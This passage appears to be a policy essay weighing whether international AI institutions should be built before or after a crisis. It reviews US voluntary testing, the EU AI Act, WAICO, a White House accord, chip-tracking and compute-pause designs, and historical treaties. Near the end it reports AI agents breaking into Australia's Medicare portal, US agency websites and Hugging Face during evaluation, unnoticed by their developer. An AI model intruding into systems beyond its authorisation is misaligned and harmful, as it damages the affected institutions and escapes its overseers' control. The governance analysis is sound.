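In the United States the testing is voluntary. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. In June President Trump ordered officials to create a process for companies to voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government. Leading companies accepted the resulting framework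 at a White House meeting on 4 August, but Fortune (2026) reported that the public would not see it. Only companies that might take part know the details, according to Forlini (2026).

These institutes could respond to a crisis faster than almost anyone else because they already have staff, methods and working relations with the companies. But the American testers cannot require companies to show them a model, and the voluntary framework gives them no power to stop its release. Secrecy is also a problem, because other governments cannot rely on a test or copy it without knowing which models it covers and what counts as passing.

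### The European Union's law

The EU's AI Act is the most complete legal instrument of its kind. In June 2026 Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored the formal machinery of fifteen international AI bodies and agreements, giving one point each for a published charter, a permanent staff, a budget, voting rules and a clear definition of membership. A law's score reflects the apparatus that implements it. Only the AI Act got all five points. The UN panel and Dialogue, scored together, got three, as did the network of safety institutes.

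Although the EU's apparatus is complete, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and the European Commission announced in December that the ban had begun to apply.

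The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pass a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. The Commission can change this threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*). The Act also lets it demand documents, evaluate a model, fine its maker and have the model withdrawn from the European market.

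In a crisis, the Commission could act without waiting for a new law if the dangerous model was on sale in Europe. Its position would be much weaker in a case like Hugging Face, where the agents were still being tested inside an American company.

### Shanghai's new organisation

China's premier proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Other countries, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam, signed later that month. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first of 38 founding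 members to ratify, and officials were still preparing the organisation for full operation, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

WAICO went from proposal to signature in a year, which was fast. The founders of the International Trade Organization took more than two years to get from their first joint proposals to the Havana charter, and the organization never opened. But WAICO's founders had an easier job because they asked members to give up very little. China's stated priorities are practical cooperation and helping countries of the Global South build their own AI capabilities.

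Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also scored each body by adding up its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO got +2, the UN bodies 0 and the AI Act −2. Counting safety against development is questionable, since China's own plan for AI governance lists safety and controllability among its principles. Still, the scores reflect a real difference in purpose.

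Before the agreement was signed, WAICO had only one of the five points for formal machinery, and nobody had said who would pay or how members would vote. The agreement has since given it a legal basis and a list of members. Even when it is fully open, WAICO may have no authority over a dangerous model, because it is meant to spread AI more widely. The United States and China would also still lead separate bodies, and responding to a serious incident would probably require both.

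### What companies promised at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, identifies as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company is to do four things:

- keep internal controls on its models, including during training
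- give a team the job of preventing unintended intrusions
- hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work
- have a committee of its own board review the auditors' reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves room for turning the steps into law "over time". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump planned to name an overseer within days and suggested a committee of about ten people.

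Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audits or can punish anyone. This is the accord's main weakness in a crisis. If an auditor found that a company could no longer control a model, the report would go to directors who answer to that company's shareholders.

The White House accord has one advantage that the GATT had in 1948. It needed no vote in Congress and could start at once. But GATT members published their commitments and could complain when another member broke them, and the accord gives outsiders no such role. Like the GATT, it could also make a permanent replacement seem less urgent.

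Görgen writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would define how companies report incidents. On 1 October it was unclear whether the White House accord would absorb the authority.

### What governments asked for at the United Nations

A week before the White House lunch, world leaders had discussed much stronger measures in New York. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) gives a sympathetic account of the week from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern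 it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

None of this created an institution. Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing but thought them insufficient. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on AI that improves itself. The declaration shows that some governments want limits, which is useful for anyone with a draft treaty. But the American president's refusal matters more for now, because most of the AI companies are American.

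### An agency that certifies countries

There are many proposals for stronger bodies. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a 2023 review that found 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Many borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the weaker successor to a failed plan for international ownership.

Belfield's proposal, one of the more detailed, combines an International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement and rewards those who accept inspection with access to advanced chips. It depends on how few firms make these chips. Belfield notes that the goods controlled under nuclear export rules each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

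Suppose a country wants to import 100,000 advanced chips for a data centre. Under Belfield's design it would go roughly like this:

1. The country passes rules for the largest training runs, those above about 10²⁶ operations, and sets up a regulator to apply them.
2. The international agency checks these rules and how well the regulator applies them. If they meet its standards, it certifies the country.
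3. Exporters may then sell the chips. Each has a unique number in a registry, and auditors make random checks that the chips are where the registry says they are.
4. Before a large run, the company gives its regulator a risk assessment and evidence of its security. Later the regulator might have to approve the run in advance.
5. During the run, auditors send coded challenges to chips chosen at random. A chip that answers too late may be busy with a run that nobody declared. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the work it is doing.
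6. If they find an undeclared run, the national regulator halts it and may penalise the company. A country whose regulator does not enforce the rules loses its right to import more chips.

In this design, the agency could act on a breach of the rules without waiting for a disaster. National regulators do most of the enforcement, and chip-exporting countries punish governments that fail to cooperate.

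Refusing new chips is weakest as a punishment where it matters most, because it does nothing about the chips a country already has and would hardly worry the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones. The agency would struggle to punish the United States much as the Security Council struggles to punish a permanent member. The design also depends on better models continuing to need more computing power. Belfield says it would be much less attractive if companies learned to train strong models with less, or to spread a training run over many small sites.

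The great merit of Belfield's plan is that its parts can work alone. It begins with evaluations by the safety institutes, then has their network and a series of AI summits develop common standards, and leaves inspections of data centres until last. The 1946 plan for atomic energy could not be adopted in pieces like this. Still, Belfield expected the whole plan to take years or decades, and Trump removed one of its foundations in January 2025 when he revoked the executive order that required American companies to report large training runs.

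Within weeks of a trigger, the existing institutes could test more models and exporters could tighten their chip controls, but the agency has no treaty, inspectors or budget.

### A pause button

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom founded the campaign group PauseAI, propose a way to enforce a worldwide stop to training runs above a set size. They compare it to a tax system, in which a law sets the rates, employers withhold tax before paying wages, and auditors look for cheating afterwards.

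Governments first limit the computing power used in a training run, the number of chips factories can make, and who can buy them. A registry tracks each chip from the factory, and sellers check who their customers are. The chips themselves enforce the training limit. Some designs would require a new licence after a certain amount of computation, and others would stop chips from linking up into large clusters. If a run exceeds the limit, the hardware shuts it down or the licence runs out. Auditors then review the supply chain and computer logs, and regulators seize illegal chips or fine the data centre.

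The ceiling has to fall over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Under the proposal, an expert panel would lower it whenever a model matches earlier performance using fewer operations.

The checks have to come first because a training run can be short. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁰ operations a second as a size of cluster that regulators might watch, and 10²⁵ operations as a possible ceiling for a run. At full speed such a cluster would pass 10²⁵ operations in 28 hours, and 10²⁶ in less than twelve days. Real training is slower, perhaps by a factor of three, but a regulator that began to look for the cluster after an alarm would often find that the run had finished. A ceiling of 10²⁵ would also be very strict, since by Belfield's figures, training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many operations.

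Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of the mechanisms, especially the changes to hardware, are not ready. They also compare the controls on hardware, tracking and law to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if one is missing. If they are right, governments would get little from adopting only part of the pause, a weakness the agency avoids. They may be too pessimistic, since a chip registry would be useful even without special chips, and export controls already exist. But replacing the chips already installed in data centres would take more than a few weeks.

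### A ban on superintelligence

Governments would also need a way to detect violations of a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They would most likely use the same tracking of chips and training runs as in the other two designs. The pause proposal takes most of its mechanisms from work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, on verifying international agreements about advanced AI.

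The treaty would also need to define what it bans, and an order Trump signed on the day of the White House accord has made that harder. It tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. Görgen notes that the order defines the new term exactly as the law already defined the old one, while asking for a new definition within 60 days. Read literally, a ban on "super intelligence" that used the order's current definition would cover every AI system in the country. Drafters would probably have to base their definition on computing power or specific abilities, and they would argue about the threshold for years.

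### Weeks from when?

| Institution or design | Stage in late 2026 | Could it act within weeks? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Operating | Yes, by assessing what happened | Any power to inspect |
| Safety and security institutes | Operating | Yes, where companies let them in | In the United States, power to demand access or stop a release |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Yes, for models on the European market | Reach over models still under test abroad |
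| WAICO | Agreement signed, one known ratification | No | Working machinery and a role in emergencies |
| White House commitments | Signed, voluntary | Only inside each company | A public body that receives the audits |
| International agency and chip agreement | On paper | Only some parts | A treaty, inspectors, American and Chinese consent |
| Compute pause | On paper | Only some parts | Suitable chips and a registry |
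| Ban on superintelligence | On paper | No | A definition and a way to check |

The answers in the third column assume that somebody notices the trigger, which people often failed to do in 2026. Görgen writes that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. OpenAI agents had also gained access to websites of the US Commerce Department and the US financial markets regulator in mid-2026. The company did not notice these intrusions, which were found by researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory.

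So a body able to start work within two weeks of an alarm could have been three months late in Australia. A duty to report incidents quickly to a named public office would help more of the institutions in the table than any other single change, and it would require no new chips or treaty. In November EconoTimes reported that Australia was planning six safety duties for companies that want to offer frontier AI there, with a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The government had not set a date for introducing the law.

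## Should institutions for AI be built before a crisis or prepared for one?

Australia's planned safety duties are an example of anticipatory governance, in which governments agree on rules before a technology does great harm. In reactive governance, they agree on rules in response to harm. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Acting early is easy, but nobody yet knows which controls a technology needs. By the time people know, controlling it has become expensive.

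Some people who work on AI want binding international rules now. Others think such rules aren't achievable yet and want drafts ready in case a crisis makes agreement possible.

### Leicht's case for preparing to react

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that meaningful agreement before advanced AI arrives is nearly impossible, mainly because the countries that matter don't want one. The United States can regulate its own companies and needs little from other countries. Any treaty that inspectors could enforce would expose confidential models and training methods, which both Washington and Beijing guard closely. Smaller countries have little leverage, and those that joined a process led by China would risk losing access to American chips and models.

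Leicht also doubts that governments could finish negotiating an agreement, because they will change their minds about what AI is before the talks end. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer markets. When AI became a political issue, ministers and heads of government took over, reopened the compromises officials had reached, and almost let the law fail. Negotiations on a global treaty that began with deepfakes and ended with weapons would probably be disrupted in the same way.

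Leicht therefore wants researchers to write proposals for leaders who will be negotiating in a hurry, perhaps at "a 2am top-level crisis meeting". The proposals should be narrow, and leaders should be able to adopt some parts without the rest. Countries that often host or broker talks, such as Switzerland and Qatar, would also need to understand AI before a crisis. As a warning, Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, whose negotiators set experts aside because their advice didn't fit the public's wish to punish Germany.

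### What the naval treaty and the Iran deal support

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Leicht points out that the naval race went on for years after the First World War despite its cost. It stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the Americans had little need for more ships.

The treaty supports Leicht's point about incentives, but it is weaker evidence that governments need a crisis. Governments acted to avoid a cost they could foresee, before any naval disaster had happened. They also had a plan ready. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference in November 1921 by naming ships that each of the three largest navies should scrap, and the five powers signed twelve weeks later. Hughes had put Henry Cabot Lodge, the senator who led the fight against Wilson's League,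 on the American delegation. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

Leicht's preferred model is the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal dealt with one risk from one country. China and Russia supported it, and Iran mostly complied. It didn't last, because the United States withdrew in 2018.

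The 2015 Iran nuclear deal came thirteen years after Iran's secret enrichment plant became public. It also relied on inspectors from the IAEA, which had existed since 1957. The negotiators would have had a much harder task if they had also needed to create an inspectorate. Leicht's best example of reactive governance therefore depended on an existing institution, and AI has no equivalent. Barack Obama also never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, so American participation rested on the president's authority alone, which made it easy for his successor to leave.

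### Chatham House's drafts and triggers

Wilkinson and colleagues share Leicht's view of the deadlock and expect a crisis to "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a solution". Their examples include financial markets frozen by failing AI systems and autonomous weapons that provoke a deadly response. Chatham House recommends that governments prepare several things in advance:

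- treaty texts with a settled core and optional parts that negotiators can match to the crisis
- red lines, meaning levels or types of AI risk that governments agree are unacceptable, so that crossing one activates a procedure such as compulsory threat reporting
- national emergency powers that switch on under defined conditions, for example to demand data or restrict a system temporarily, with courts able to check their use
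- formal crisis duties for the AI safety institutes, which could also form joint rapid-response teams

The closest precedent is the American emergency currency of 1908, and even that law needed amending within days of the crisis of 1914.

Chatham House's own example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. An American-led draft had been ready for years, which is good evidence that a draft can remain usable until governments are willing to adopt it. But ordinary diplomacy, not an emergency, made them willing. They also amended an existing treaty, the 1987 Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, which already had members, regular meetings and a fund. No comparable AI treaty exists for a new draft to amend.

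The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, which Wilkinson and colleagues also cite, is better evidence for the value of preparing for a crisis. Within five months governments adopted two conventions, one on reporting accidents that could affect other countries and one on helping after them. The IAEA had already published guidelines on both subjects.

Governments would have to agree on red lines in advance, which Leicht thinks is unlikely. Chatham House suggests separating agreeing on a text from committing to it. Officials could settle the wording in a forum such as the UN's Global Dialogue and leave enforcement and cost-sharing until later. That could work for incident reports or testing methods. It would be less useful for the questions that defeated the 1946 atomic energy plan, such as who submits to inspection first, because it postpones them.

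### Crisis, power and the "we" who should act

Matthijs Maas wants people to choose deliberately how to govern AI. In a review of Maas's book, Chesterman replies that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis", and cites the two world wars, Hiroshima and the gas attacks of the First World War. Chesterman also objects that the book's more than 400 uses of "we" hide who would do the governing. States and companies have different kinds of power and may not want to use it for a common purpose.

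The record supports Chesterman's claim about power more clearly than his claim about crisis. A crisis was not enough in 1946, when the great powers still couldn't agree less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The European Coal and Steel Community was created under a deadline and allied pressure, but there had been no new catastrophe since 1945.

Chesterman allows one main exception, the Montreal Protocol. Governments signed it two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and before the damage to people's health had become severe. The first version only required them to halve their use of the main chemicals, and they tightened it in 1990. Chesterman contrasts this with climate change, where the science is fairly clear but action is still difficult. Industry could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which probably explains much of the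 difference. AI companies have no obvious substitute for building more capable models.

### The case for acting now

*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Robinson's position predates the incidents of 2026. The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes her, called for an international AI safety body in May 2023.

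Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to ban superintelligence "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, gave a different reason for urgency when he told the Human Rights Council that delay only benefits the technology companies and their owners (New Vision, *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief*, 2026). A week later he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'*, 2026).

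The nuclear precedent partly supports building institutions before a crisis. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 dealt mostly with bombs that countries had not yet built. President John F. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. But governments negotiated the treaty after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and after the Cuban missile crisis. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War, which shows that rivals can work together, but by then smallpox had been killing people for centuries.

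### If organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, disagree with one of the assumptions behind the urgency of building new institutions. They accept that advanced AI will transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, though in need of serious reform. They want a broad set of defences against AI risks, and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

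The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. If AI spreads at a similar pace, governments will have time to adapt labour law, schools and financial supervision, and a single crisis may matter less than steady reform.

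This reasoning is strongest for harms that depend on people adopting AI and weaker for harms that begin inside a company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still under evaluation, so slow adoption elsewhere gave no protection. Resilience in the narrower sense, such as better security at the companies under attack, would still have helped.

### Twenty doublings

The most common objection to learning from the 1940s is the speed of AI progress. One measure of that speed comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that this horizon now doubles about every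 3.6 months.

The UN took about 72 months from the first American planning committee in December 1939 to the first General Assembly in January 1946. That is 20 doublings at 3.6 months each. The Coal and Steel Community took 26 months from Schuman's declaration to the day its treaty took effect, or about 7 doublings. The table adds two recent cases and repeats the calculation with METR's earlier doubling time of seven months.

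| Process | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Horizon multiplied by | Doublings at 7 months | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN, first planning to first Assembly | 72 | 20 | 1 million | 10.3 | 1,250 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to passage | 36 or more | 10 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 35 |
| Coal and Steel Community, declaration to treaty in force | 26 | 7.2 | 150 | 3.7 | 13 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposal to signature | 12 | 3.3 | 10 | 1.7 | 3 |

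Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks. Multiplied by 150, that is about 4,000 hours, or two years of one person's work. Multiplied by a million, it is roughly 14,000 years, and nobody could time people on a task that long. The calculation helps show how long a treaty takes relative to the pace of AI progress, but it is not a forecast of what models will do in 2032.

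One reason is that the growth rate changes. At the older doubling time, the horizon's growth factor over the UN's six years would be more than 800 times smaller. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier update, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. METR's November figure is about as fast as the pace in that analysis, so growth had not yet slowed.

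Growth could also speed up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit the acceleration.

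METR's time horizon also covers only some kinds of work. In METR's tests, models did worse when a task needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A regulator also needs to know how dangerous a model is, and the danger doesn't double when the time horizon does.

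Even with these caveats, seven doublings is a long time to go without acting. The history suggests that drafting earlier, the usual reply to the speed objection, would save less time than it seems. Monnet drafted his plan in a few weeks, while ratification took 15 months, or four doublings. The UN took six years, but that included a period in 1940 when the Americans had shelved the project, and the first Assembly met within 17 months of the start of negotiations at Dumbarton Oaks. Arrangements that let work begin before ratification, such as the UN's Preparatory Commission, saved more time.

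Another reply is to write rules that officials can update. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* criticizes the EU AI Act for taking over three years to pass and predicts that it will be hard to amend. Most of the Act is hard to amend, but the European Commission can change the computing threshold for the most powerful models by itself.

### Companies own the technology

Governments owned the atomic bomb in 1945. Today, Chesterman writes, a few firms in a few countries control AI computing power, model development and release decisions. When UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, they committed to bring their digital laws into line with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. Chatham House adds that companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, so governments may not detect a threat.

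Institutions have governed privately owned industries before. Private firms mined the coal and ran many of the steelworks that the High Authority governed, and it could demand their records and fine them. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments agreed on tougher capital rules for private banks. Chesterman also lists powers that states still have, above all American export controls on advanced chips, but their use depends on who is in office. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to some models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and the Trump administration declined to enforce that rule.

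The coal and steel precedent differs from AI in that officials in 1952 understood blast furnaces about as well as the owners did. Few governments understand frontier models as well as the companies that build them, which makes the safety institutes more important than their small legal powers suggest.

### No defeated side and no willing sponsor

The victors of 1945 could write rules without asking Germany or Japan, and the Coal and Steel Community depended on West Germany wanting to escape Allied controls. Neither leading AI power has been defeated or is trying to escape foreign controls, so the UN and Bretton Woods are poor guides to an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

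The United States and the Soviet Union, however, reached agreements on other matters without either having defeated the other, including the Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hatz's review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like. That condition resembles the shared diagnosis behind the successful designs more than it resembles a military victory.

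The lack of a sponsor may be a harder problem. Every design that governments put into use had a sponsor able to pay for it. The United States could easily pay for an AI agency, but *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the UN that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". China sponsors its own body, and Leicht expects any Chinese-led proposal to fail without equally strong American backing.

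The best reply is that a sponsor's interests can change faster than a treaty can be written. The American administration that scrapped controls on model weights was arranging government tests of new models by mid-2026, after an Anthropic model showed how much AI could help hackers. The tests are voluntary, so this is a small change. Middle powers can also draft proposals that a stronger country later adopts, as France did in 1950. Leicht doubts, however, that today's middle powers know enough about AI to do this.

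### Harder to check than battleships

Navies in the 1920s could count one another's battleships, and IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium. Trained models are harder to track because they are files that anyone with access can copy. Chips are physical, but they emit no radiation, so hidden chips are harder to find than hidden nuclear material. Hatz calls verification a dominant theme in the proposals for AI institutions and agreements.

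Baker, one of the more optimistic authors in Hatz's review, argues that inspectors could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear arms control has handled, if they concentrate on chips and if researchers develop the methods in advance. The second condition favours early work even on Leicht's view, because leaders can sign an agreement overnight in a crisis, but researchers can't develop a reliable way to monitor chips that quickly.

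Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its security. Ord, also cited in Hatz's review, concludes that an AI project with equally good security would still have rivals close behind it. Its leaders would have little time for safety research if they had left it until the end.

### A crisis that people can't read

Both Leicht and Chatham House assume that the crisis will be recognisable. In 2026 it wasn't clear that one had happened. The Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, caused alarm that September. Sinha counts this as one of a series of alarms, with at least one a year since a 2023 open letter asked companies to pause large AI experiments. Sinha thinks such alarms rest on misleading metaphors and distract lawmakers.

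That pattern could mean that the alarms are exaggerated and governments were right not to react. It could also mean that the alarms are accurate and governments are getting used to them, which would make the next warning less likely to prompt action.

Chatham House proposes joint attribution, in which several governments investigate an incident together and publish an agreed cause. Without it, the cause can remain in dispute, as with the origin of COVID-19. Defined red lines would also help, since officials would only have to show that a system had crossed one. That would still require access to a company's records, and the company might dispute the finding.

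### A crisis that leaves nobody to react

Every institution in the historical record was built by survivors. Millions died after the League of Nations failed, but governments survived to send delegates to San Francisco to found the United Nations. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. If that is even roughly right, holding draft institutions in reserve for a crisis may fail because nobody may be able to respond when it comes.

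History can't refute this argument, because no one would survive a catastrophe of that kind to record it. The usual reply is that smaller accidents will come first and prompt action. The incidents of 2026 were small accidents, and so far they have led to voluntary commitments and an advisory panel's report. Another reply is to set red lines based on what a model can do, so that the emergency procedure starts before any harm occurs. The plan would then act ahead of a crisis instead of reacting to one, but it would need the advance agreement that Leicht doubts.

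Suppose, for illustration, that ready drafts give governments a 50 percent chance of good rules after a recoverable crisis and no chance after an unrecoverable one, while an early treaty has a 10 percent chance of adoption and would work in either case. Preparation is then better unless more than 80 percent of the likely crises are unrecoverable. If the early treaty's chance of adoption is 25 percent, that threshold falls to 50 percent. Leicht and Miotti differ on how likely governments are to sign anything now, so they could agree about the danger and still disagree about strategy.

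For some measures, governments could do both. Negotiators could propose incident reporting, a chip registry or inspection methods today and use the same texts after a crisis. A ban on superintelligence is harder to prepare piece by piece, because a country that stopped would want to know that its rivals had stopped too.
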